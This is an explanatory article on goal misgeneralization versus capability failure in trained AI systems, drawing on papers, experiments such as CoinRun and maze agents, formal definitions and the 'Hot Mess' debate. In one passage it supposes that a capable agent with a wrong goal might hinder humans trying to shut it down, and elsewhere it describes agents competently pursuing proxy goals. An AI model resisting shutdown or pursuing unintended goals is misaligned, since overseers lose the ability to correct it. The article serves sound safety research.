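# Capability Robustness and Goal Robustness: Losing the Skill or Pursuing the Wrong Goal

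## Two ways to fail outside the training situations

Capability robustness and goal robustness describe how a trained AI system behaves in situations unlike those in its training. Capability robustness is how well the system's skills hold up, and goal robustness is how well it keeps to the goal its designers intended. A system can lose either one and keep the other. AI safety researchers, who drew this distinction in the late 2010s, worry more about a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, because it can do damage that an incompetent system would not.

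Most work on the subject deals with reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and reward. A program acts in an environment, usually simulated, and its designers assign a number, the reward, to the results of its actions. At first the program acts more or less at random. A training algorithm then adjusts it, often over millions of steps, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The result is a policy, the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it observes, usually in the form of a neural network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training is finished, the network's output no longer depends on the reward or other objective that shaped it. High reward in training shows that the policy suited the training situations, but not what it will do elsewhere.

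The situations a system trains on, and how often each kind occurs, make up its training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system now meets. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gives some ordinary cases. Engineers train a robot in simulation and then run it in the real world, where the physics differs slightly. A factory controller learns from episodes of fixed length and then runs continuously while conditions around it drift. A game-playing agent can also cause a shift itself by getting good enough to reach parts of the game it has never seen.

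### One robot, four outcomes

Suppose a firm trains a delivery robot in its head office. The robot earns a point for every parcel it brings to the post room, at the far end of the ground-floor corridor. After some weeks it delivers forty parcels a day. Its behaviour so far is consistent with two goals, taking parcels to the post room or taking them to the end of the corridor. Both would have earned the same points on every trip, so the reward could not favour either. The firm then moves the robot to a new building with glass partitions, where the post room is beside the entrance and the corridor ends at a fire exit.

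| | Goal holds | Goal fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill holds** | The robot steers round the glass and delivers to the post room. | The robot steers round the glass, passes the post room and stacks its parcels against the fire exit. |
| **Skill fails** | The robot turns towards the post room, runs into a partition and stops. | The robot sets off for the end of the corridor, runs into a partition and stops. |

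The robot at the fire exit is a case of goal misgeneralization because it competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A robot stuck against the glass is a capability failure because the bad result comes from lost or missing skill. The two stuck robots look much the same. Without the skill, a robot shows little behaviour from which to infer its goal, so a firm that saw only the stuck robot could not be sure which of the two it had.

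*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in a single trained agent. The agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a lost skill. When they swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, the agent crossed the landscape as capably as before but pursued the wrong goal, following its partner from sphere to sphere and incurring penalties even though it could observe its past reward. It scored well below the 0 or 1 that it would usually have earned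 by doing nothing or acting at random.

The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, as was the reward for the robot at the fire exit. This is how goal misgeneralization differs from the better-known problem of a badly chosen reward. If the firm had instead given its robot a point for every scan at the post-room door, the robot might have learned to scan one parcel all day, which is exactly what that reward would have encouraged.

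### From malign failure to goal misgeneralization

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, divided failures along these lines in 2018, while asking how to guarantee that a powerful system never fails too badly. He called a failure benign if the system meets something new, cannot handle it and performs poorly, and malign if the system keeps behaving competently but pursues an unintended goal. He counted a failure as benign even when the resulting behaviour serves an outside attacker, so the tricks that beat superhuman Go programs seem to exploit benign failures.

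Christiano also conceded that the line can blur. Suppose a system predicts what a person prefers, then searches through every strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the original mistake is one of knowledge, but the search leads the system to work capably against what the person actually prefers.

A year later, Hubinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion by studying mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search over plans or actions for whatever scores highest on an objective represented inside them. Nobody specifies this inner objective directly. Training finds a network whose inner objective produced good results in the training situations, but that objective may differ from the intended one in other situations. In their toy example, every door in a maze happens to be red, and the agent earns reward for reaching a door.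 An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents head for different things, though both still find their way reliably.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the five authors, made the general point that August in a short note from the same collaboration. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) describes two ways for a learned optimizer to score badly in a new situation: it "simply breaks", or it competently achieves something other than the training objective. Mikulik matched these to Christiano's benign and malign failures and proposed treating robustness as having two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment.

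The note was still about networks that search. Rohin Shah welcomed the distinction in the *Alignment Newsletter* that September because Shah preferred to think about models whose capabilities are robust and whose goal is not, and to leave aside whether they search internally, "a much hairier question". Later usage also stopped depending on search. Hubinger's 2020 vocabulary had separate entries for "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". Both terms referred to the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve, and networks that search became a special case.

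Koch and colleagues adopted the term "objective robustness" and stated that the goal need not exist as a distinct object inside the agent. They also provided what they believed were the first deliberate demonstrations of objective robustness failure. In the best known, an agent that had learned to collect a coin at the end of each level of a video game ran past the coin once the researchers moved it. A revised version of the paper, published in 2022 with Lauro Langosco as first author, renamed the failure "goal misgeneralization", which became the usual term. Older texts use "objective robustness" or "alignment robustness" where newer ones refer to goals, with nearly the same meaning.

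The distinction has changed little since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still requires that a system be robustly capable at some other goal before its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers, discusses the unreliability of present systems in one chapter and goal misgeneralization in another, on loss of control. It describes goal misgeneralization as one way a model can come to have goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The report's glossary separates the two kinds of failure less clearly, because its entry for "out-of-distribution failure" covers any failure to perform the intended function on unfamiliar inputs, which would include both the stuck robot and the robot at the fire exit.

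### Why more robustness can be worse

Robustness can be defined as a single quantity: the difference between how well a system does the intended task in its training situations and how well it does in new ones. For the delivery robot, performance is the number of parcels that reach the post room each day. That number was forty in the old building. In the new building it stays near forty in one of the four outcomes and falls to roughly zero in the other three, so this measure cannot distinguish a robot that has stalled from one that is blocking an escape route.

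It is also a poor guide to repairs. Suppose the firm finds its robot stuck against the glass and fits better sensors. If the robot's goal was the post room, deliveries recover. If its goal was the end of the corridor, the score stays at zero and forty parcels a day now pile up at the fire exit. In that case, the firm has made the robot's capabilities more robust but the building more dangerous. Mikulik concluded that robust capabilities are good only to the extent that robust alignment matches them, and that people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation rather than competent at the wrong thing. For example, a capable enough agent might hinder human attempts to shut it down, provided its skills extend to situations in which humans are trying to do so.

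Koch and colleagues go further, arguing that incompetence can cause only accidents, so the damage is bounded, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The claim about incompetence seems to me too broad for any system with real responsibilities, because how bad an accident can get depends on what the system controls. Christiano had already allowed that benign failures might pose an existential risk where the stakes are high enough. The claim about wrong goals is more convincing. A stalled robot does not work around the people who come to move it, but a system competent enough to pursue a goal past obstacles may treat those people as another obstacle.

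All of this matters only if systems often stay coherent in unfamiliar situations rather than behaving erratically. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, some on one object and some on two in succession, and then placed each agent in mazes holding two objects. The 24 possible objects gave 276 pairs, and for each pair they recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 episodes. If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score per object should predict which of any two it will usually go for. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, even though nothing in the training required such consistency. However, the mazes were of a familiar kind, so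 the test did little to challenge the agents' navigation skills. It shows that preferences can stay orderly when the objects change, but is weaker evidence about shifts that also disrupt navigation.

The single scale has a clear metric, the drop in performance on the training objective. Mikulik acknowledged that neither of the two axes yet had an obvious one, but offered them as a compelling intuitive framing.

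### Beliefs, planning and the goal

Some agents have parts that correspond to the distinction between capabilities and goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one called PlaNet, which chooses its actions with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the environment from the agent's observations. The transition model predicts the next state from a given state and action. The reward model estimates the reward for a state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards the reward model estimates along the way, and refines its plan towards the sequences that score best.

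The state estimate and transition model serve as the agent's beliefs about the world, generating and comparing sequences is its planning, and the reward model serves as its goal. A delivery robot built this way could fail in the new building because it mistook a glass partition for open corridor (a false belief), because it had an accurate map but its search stopped before finding a way around (poor planning), or because it assigned reward to the end of the corridor (a wrong goal). The first two are capability failures, and the third is a goal failure.

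Ngo and colleagues observe that a better transition model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, improving the transition model alone could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Planning provides the clearest examples of a system losing skill while keeping its goal. In the discussion beneath *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked whether a capability failure can ever happen without a failure of the objective. Another gave the example of robots that search for plans that score well on a hand-written reward function. In new surroundings, such robots often do badly because the search cannot find a good plan, even though the goal written in their code has not changed.

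Failures caused by false beliefs are harder to classify. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that set themselves intermediate targets and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false estimates reduces both kinds of failure by making the agent better at reaching its targets and less likely to favour one it should have rejected. When an agent pursues a bad target because it misjudged what it could reach, the fault is in a belief, so this is a capability failure, even though from outside the agent seems to have a bad goal.

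## Definitions and measures that separate a wrong goal from a lost skill

The delivery robot is easy to classify because we know its goal from the story. Researchers who put a real system in a new situation see only its behavior and its score, so they need a rule for deciding which kind of failure occurred. Three papers offer formal definitions, which do not always agree.

### Agents and devices

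*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of the same behaviour. One treats the system as an agent that chooses actions to earn some reward, and the other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. Laurent Orseau and two colleagues proposed this comparison in 2018. The better explanation is the one that makes the observed behaviour more probable.

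Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Nobody knows in advance which reward an agent would be pursuing, so the agent explanation averages over all the candidate reward functions R, weighting each by its prior probability P(R). The device explanation does the same with devices d:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over reward functions R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over devices d

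A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device). The second condition limits the definition to failures that look purposeful, since low reward alone would cover every failure. The same quantities can be used to infer which goal the system seems to have, because the probability of each candidate goal R, given the trajectory, is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R).

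To check the definition, the researchers generated paths on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every accessible square was equally likely beforehand to be the goal. An agent heads for its goal square. A device observes only what kind of square lies directly ahead of it. Both sometimes move at random, and the calculation averages over every rate of random movement, from never to always.

The researchers scripted four kinds of path. The first kind, for familiar conditions, is the shortest route to a goal square that never changes. A robust path leads to the goal even when the goal has moved. A misgeneralizing path takes the shortest route to where the goal used to be. A capability-failure path imitates a policy that has memorized a single route. From an unfamiliar starting square, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the memorized route, which it then follows.

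| Path | −ln P(τ), agent | −ln P(τ), device | Reported probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The two middle columns are negative log-likelihoods, so a smaller number means a better explanation. Call them A for the agent and D for the device. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

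P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(A − D))

For the misgeneralizing path, A − D is 14.1 − 30, or −15.9. Since e^15.9 is about 8 million, the path is about 8 million times more probable if an agent produced it, and the probability of "agent" is almost exactly 1. For the capability failure, A − D is 3. Since e^3 is about 20, the probability of "agent" is about 1/21, or 0.047. The reported probability of 0.0674 corresponds to an A − D of about 2.63, which is compatible with the table because 72 and 69 are rounded and the true difference could be anywhere between 2 and 4.

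A goal explains the purposeful paths much better than a device does because a single goal accounts for every step, while a device that detects only one square ahead has little information about which way to turn in open space. A random path has no pattern that would help either explanation predict the moves. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, which is almost exactly the device's score. The test therefore separates the two explanations much more clearly for purposeful paths than for random ones.

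The calculation was also tested on behaviour scripted to fit one category. A trained network may not fit so neatly, because it may be competent in one part of a new environment and incompetent in another. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For their video-game agents, they counted outcomes instead. They treated dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, and reaching the end of the level without the coin as goal misgeneralization.

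### Whether the system could have done the task

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the system has this capability, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. They argue that if the system lacks the capability, the failure counts as a lost skill.

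They consider a system capable of a task in a given setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there more quickly than it could learn the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a prompt or training the system further on a small amount of data. They call this definition provisional. They consider the system's behaviour consistent with the goal of doing that task if it already does the task well there without tuning.

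The definition doesn't depend on rewards, so it also covers systems not trained with reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then works out the answer. Every sample had two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, 8. It could do the arithmetic but failed to avoid a needless question, and its behaviour fitted a different goal, asking at least one question before answering.

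Consistency with some goal is a weak requirement on its own, because any behaviour is consistent with the goal of behaving in exactly that way. For example, the agent that got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers turned its view upside down could be described as competently pursuing the goal of staying there. Shah and colleagues therefore require each of their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the system scores close to the maximum, though what counts as non-trivial remains a matter of judgement.

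The condition about capability changes how some systems are classified when they act purposefully on a false belief. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is the post room, but its old map places the post room at the end of the corridor, so it carries forty parcels a day to the fire exit there. Its reward is low and a single destination explains all its trips, so it has misgeneralized according to the agents-and-devices test. The scripted misgeneralizing paths on the grid could equally have come from a policy that was looking for the goal but had not detected that the goal had moved.

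Under the definition with the added condition, the answer depends on what it would take to correct the robot. If the robot cannot read the signs in the new building and would need months of retraining to find the post room, it is not capable of the intended goal there, and this is a capability failure. But if a one-line instruction with the new location would be enough, the robot counts as capable, and the failure is goal misgeneralization even though only the map was wrong. This result is awkward because most people would be least willing to blame the robot's goal for a mistake that disappears as soon as someone supplies the facts.

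### A definition built for proofs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines goal misgeneralization to prove a result about training. It represents an environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Some variables are chance events, some are the agent's decisions, and one is the utility, the score that training rewards. An arrow into a decision stands for information the agent has when it decides. In the delivery robot's diagram, the chance variables would include the positions of the post room and the end of the corridor, the decision would be where to take a parcel, and the utility U would be 1 if the parcel reached the post room and 0 otherwise. The paper models a distribution shift as an intervention, such as moving the post room to the entrance, that changes the probabilities of some variables.

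In this framework, an agent is a rule that supplies a policy for every possible distribution. It is robustly capable with respect to a utility U on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest expected U on each of them. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions, but on the new distributions it is robustly capable with respect to some other utility, V, and its policies do very badly on U.

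Two further definitions describe when this can happen. Training is ambiguous between U and V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. V diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy optimal for V does very badly on U. Let V be 1 when a parcel reaches the end of the corridor. U and V reward the same trips in the head office, so training is ambiguous between them, but they diverge in the new building.

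The paper's Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable with respect to U on the training distributions. It states that if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the method may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes. Suppose an agent is optimal for V everywhere, such as a robot that flawlessly takes parcels to the end of whatever corridor it is in. Because training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U on the training distributions, so the method may produce it. Because V diverges from U, there is some distribution on which the agent does very badly on U. This must be a new distribution, since the agent is optimal for U on all the training ones. The agent therefore pursues V perfectly there but fails at U, which is the definition of goal misgeneralization.

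The proof is short because it assumes a training method that may produce any capable agent, and so has no tendency to favour the intended goal. Real training methods favour some policies over others, and the lemma does not give the probability that a particular method will produce the wrong one. Developers can remove a particular ambiguity, for instance by including a building where the post room is not at the end of the corridor, but some other divergent goal may still fit the enlarged training set.

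Some ambiguities are hard to remove this way. In one of the paper's examples, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who happens to make no mistakes during training. A model that reports whether the code is correct and a model that predicts the engineer's opinion would get the same score. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer cannot supply the labels that would distinguish them.

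The definition is too strict for classifying real systems because it requires perfect policies. A robot that needlessly dropped one parcel a year would not count as robustly capable of anything. Elsewhere the paper measures degrees of capability by regret, which is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy, but its definition of goal misgeneralization does not use regret. The definition is also too loose, because it does not specify how badly an agent must do on U to have done "very" badly.

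The looseness concerns false beliefs. The paper distinguishes the true diagram of the environment from the agent's own model of it, using the example of two football referees. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time but wrong on this occasion, and nobody in that position could have done better. The other has linesmen who are always right but suspects them of taking bribes, ignores their signal and disallows a good goal. The paper attributes the second referee's error to a lack of capability, because the information was available and a false model of the situation kept the referee from using it.

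However, the formal definition does not mention the agent's model. It requires only that the agent's policies on the new distributions be optimal for some other utility. The robot with the old map can meet that requirement, because its trips are optimal for reaching the end of the corridor. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which the paper relies on elsewhere, limits the problem by showing that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that is close to optimal under every shift must have a nearly accurate causal model. But the new distributions in the definition may cover only a single building, where a robot with the wrong map and a robot with the wrong goal can make exactly the same trips.

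### Timing a replacement

The definitions sort failures into kinds but don't measure how much skill a system has kept. Mikulik's note gave no metric for either axis, and in a comment under it, William_S proposed a way to measure skill separately from the goal. Experimenters first apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to what the system does in the new situation. They then train a fresh system until it earns as much of the inferred reward as the original does. The number of training steps this takes measures the original's skill.

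For the robot at the fire exit, the inferred reward would be something like delivering parcels to the end of the corridor, and a new robot might need weeks of training to do this as well. For the robot stuck against the glass, the inferred reward might be standing next to a partition, which a new robot would learn almost at once. The measure ranks the two correctly without anyone having to judge by eye which looks competent. It also fits well with the definition of capability that Shah and colleagues use, because it measures the effort of learning from scratch to achieve whatever goal the system appears to have.

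The weak point is inferring the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the two are related. One common model assumes optimal behaviour, and another assumes noisy choices that favour better actions. They note that human behaviour is much more complex than any of the common models allow. For a trained network in an unfamiliar situation, the model must also assume how competently the network behaves, which is what the procedure is meant to measure. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour will treat every swerve of a damaged robot as intended. A fresh system might then need a long time to learn such an intricate reward, and the procedure would rate the damaged robot as highly skilled.

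### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoid inferring a goal at all. They give the same model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Their main quantity, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

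error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error, summed over the questions

A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors come entirely from variance. The paper treats errors dominated by bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and compares errors dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

In the coding tasks, a model writes a repair for a piece of software, which passes or fails a set of automatic tests. If its repairs pass a given test in a fraction p of runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). A model that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error of 0.2, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8. A model that passes in 6 of 30 runs has an error of 0.8 and an error-incoherence of 0.2. On any single test, error-incoherence equals the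 pass rate, so a model that passes the test more often scores as more incoherent on it.

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. Besides coding, the tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective. In all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the researchers also split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

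One forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that this correlation could come from the questions rather than the models. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the available answers look defensible than a short one can, whichever model is reasoning. The correlation would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence about how models fail.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

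The experiment most relevant to the distinction between goals and skills used much smaller networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate each step of an algorithm that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own previous steps. As the networks got larger, both bias and variance fell, but bias fell much faster. The researchers concluded that networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

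RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias caused by a lack of ability is different from bias caused by a lack of propensity. A small network that stops before reaching the lowest point is not trying to reach a different one. The objection is sound because the networks had only one function to learn, and no other goal fitted the training data equally well. The experiment could show that skill improves with size, but it was unlikely to produce a wrong goal.

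RobertM adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, as would a rock. A member of the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team member also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence", but its abstract still suggests that future systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

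That suggestion depends on treating systematic error as the sign of a wrong goal, which the paper's analysis of bias does not support. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the intended objective and the training objective, which they consider negligible in their tasks, and the gap between the training objective and the model's average behaviour. The second gap includes goal misgeneralization, but it also includes any consistent incompetence. For example, a delivery robot that has lost the skill of avoiding a partition, and drives into it every morning, makes a systematic error with no variance.

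A wrong goal can also produce varied behaviour. A robot that works to keep parcels out of the post room might hide them in a different cupboard each day. All of its error is bias if the firm records only whether parcels reach the post room, but much of it is variance if the firm records where they end up. The coding measure has the same limitation, because thirty different botched repairs and thirty copies of one deliberate sabotage all fail the test, so both sets get an error-incoherence of 0.

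Variance also has mixed causes. Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes that a model may lose track of information it saw early in a long task, may never look for information it needed, or may have the wrong values for the situation. The post suggests rerunning the failures, first with the relevant information restored just before the decision and then with a way for the model to ask for more. Failures that persist through both would be due to wrong values. The post predicts few of these but reports no results.

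Repeated sampling keeps the situation the same, but evidence of a goal comes from changing the situation and seeing whether the system finds another way to the same outcome. If the firm starts its robots from a different entrance, the robot that has lost its skill will probably get stuck against another partition, while the robot whose goal is the end of the corridor will find a new route to the fire exit.

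## How a goal goes wrong while the skill holds

The delivery robot's smooth progress through the new building is somewhat unrealistic, because it trained in a single head office. It could have earned full reward there by memorizing a sequence of turns, which would fail in a building with a different layout. To get a robot that can steer through any building and still heads for the fire exit, the firm would have to train it in hundreds of buildings, all with the post room at the end of the corridor.

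Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must vary enough that the agent learns a general skill, and it must contain a proxy, something that accompanies the reward in training but not reliably elsewhere. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions. Since pursuing either the intended goal or the proxy earns high reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues point out that the random numbers a network starts from can also affect which solution it reaches.

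An agent tends to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. The proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, such as a position on the screen, or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected people for the number of their descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

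### Coins, cheese and keys

To demonstrate the effect, Langosco and colleagues modified several games from Procgen, a collection of simple video games that generates new levels automatically so that agents cannot rely on memorized levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it but still got past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level.

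Training on many different levels had not helped, because the coin was at the end of every one. Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place, and more randomization brought further improvement.

Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin in training was not completely indifferent to coins. An agent that simply runs right will hit some of them by accident, so the researchers worked out how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed less often than that.

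In the maze game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and in new mazes the agent went to that corner and ignored the cheese. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, making the region larger each time. Going to the corner now often missed the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The result probably differs from CoinRun because heading toward the corner is still the right direction when the cheese is near it, whereas an agent that runs past a misplaced coin earns nothing.

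A proxy can also be based on colour rather than position. Another maze agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Its training gave no reason to favour colour over shape, so the choice came from the learner's bias. This counts as a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

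An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a proxy that matches the reward imperfectly. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

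Shah and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in a game whose training did contain evidence against the wrong goal. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were almost always present in these episodes, so an agent that always preferred shields would do nearly as well as one that preferred them only in danger. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been eating apples, even though in training it had earned rewards for apples and never for shields. An agent that trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one that trained on 200.

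### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent learned two wrong goals, one in its actor and one in its critic. Many reinforcement learning agents have these two parts. The actor is the policy that chooses moves, and the critic produces a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present state. Because training strengthens moves that turn out better than the critic predicted, one might expect the actor to head for whatever the critic rates highly.

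Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers then made the end wall permeable, the estimates peaked with the agent just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training. An actor with the same goal as the critic would have stopped there or come back, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

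The critic's proxy was the place beside the wall, while the actor's was moving right. An agent's value estimates are therefore limited evidence of its goal. In this kind of agent, the critic guides training but the actor chooses moves without it, so the actor could have the wrong goal even if the critic's estimates were perfectly correct.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Each of these agents trained on one task, whereas developers usually train a modern system in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young designed their maze experiments to find out which effects of an earlier stage remain after later training. Twelve of their 108 agents spent 3 million steps learning to reach a single object, such as a red cross. The other 96 started as copies of those twelve and trained for another 3 million steps, each on a red or black object. An agent gained 1 point for reaching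 the object and lost 0.1 for every other move.

The object scores that predicted about 90% of the agents' held-out choices are Elo scores, as used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

P(agent reaches A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A gap of 200 points means that the agent reaches the higher-scoring object about three times in four.

The scores show that an agent's goal can depend heavily on the details of the training object. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses of any colour, while an agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things of any shape. Overall, shape influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. In the test with the yellow gem, colour had influenced choices more than shape, so neither result supports a general rule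 about which feature a network will favour.

Goals learned early in training persisted after the training object changed. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, but the new feature gained little value. For example, after its training moved from another red object to a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained on the red cross from the start.

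Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history without examining the network. In a simplified version, every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values equally until they add up to a fixed total. The values then stop rising because the agent already reaches the object reliably. Suppose the fixed total is 8 and all values start at 0.

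| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 6 | 2 | 4 |

In the middle row, the red diamond stage brings red and diamond to 4 each. When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 4 because it is red. It needs only another 4, which red and cross share equally, so red rises to 6 and cross to 2, half the value cross would have had without the earlier training. The red cross is now worth 8, but the red diamond is worth 10. If offered both, this agent would usually choose the red diamond, its old goal, even though it performs the new task as well as its designers wanted.

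The full method allows some features to gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It represents an object by a list φ of ones and zeros that records which of ten features it has. A list w of ten numbers changes during training, and a table S translates these numbers into the values of the features. A stage of training on an object changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

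Here 1/τ is the fixed total, φ·Sw is the value the object already has, and Sᵀφ is the direction in which training on the object moves the numbers. The table above follows from setting 1/τ to 8 and using an S that leaves the numbers unchanged.

Brown and Young fitted the method to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The method has 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together, while each agent is a network with 4.8 million parameters. In the hardest test, they fitted these numbers to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two. They measured error as the divergence between predicted and observed frequencies, so lower is better. The method scored 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that considered only the last stage and 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version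 that ignored the order of the stages came fairly close, at 0.202, so the objects an agent trained on evidently matter more than their order.

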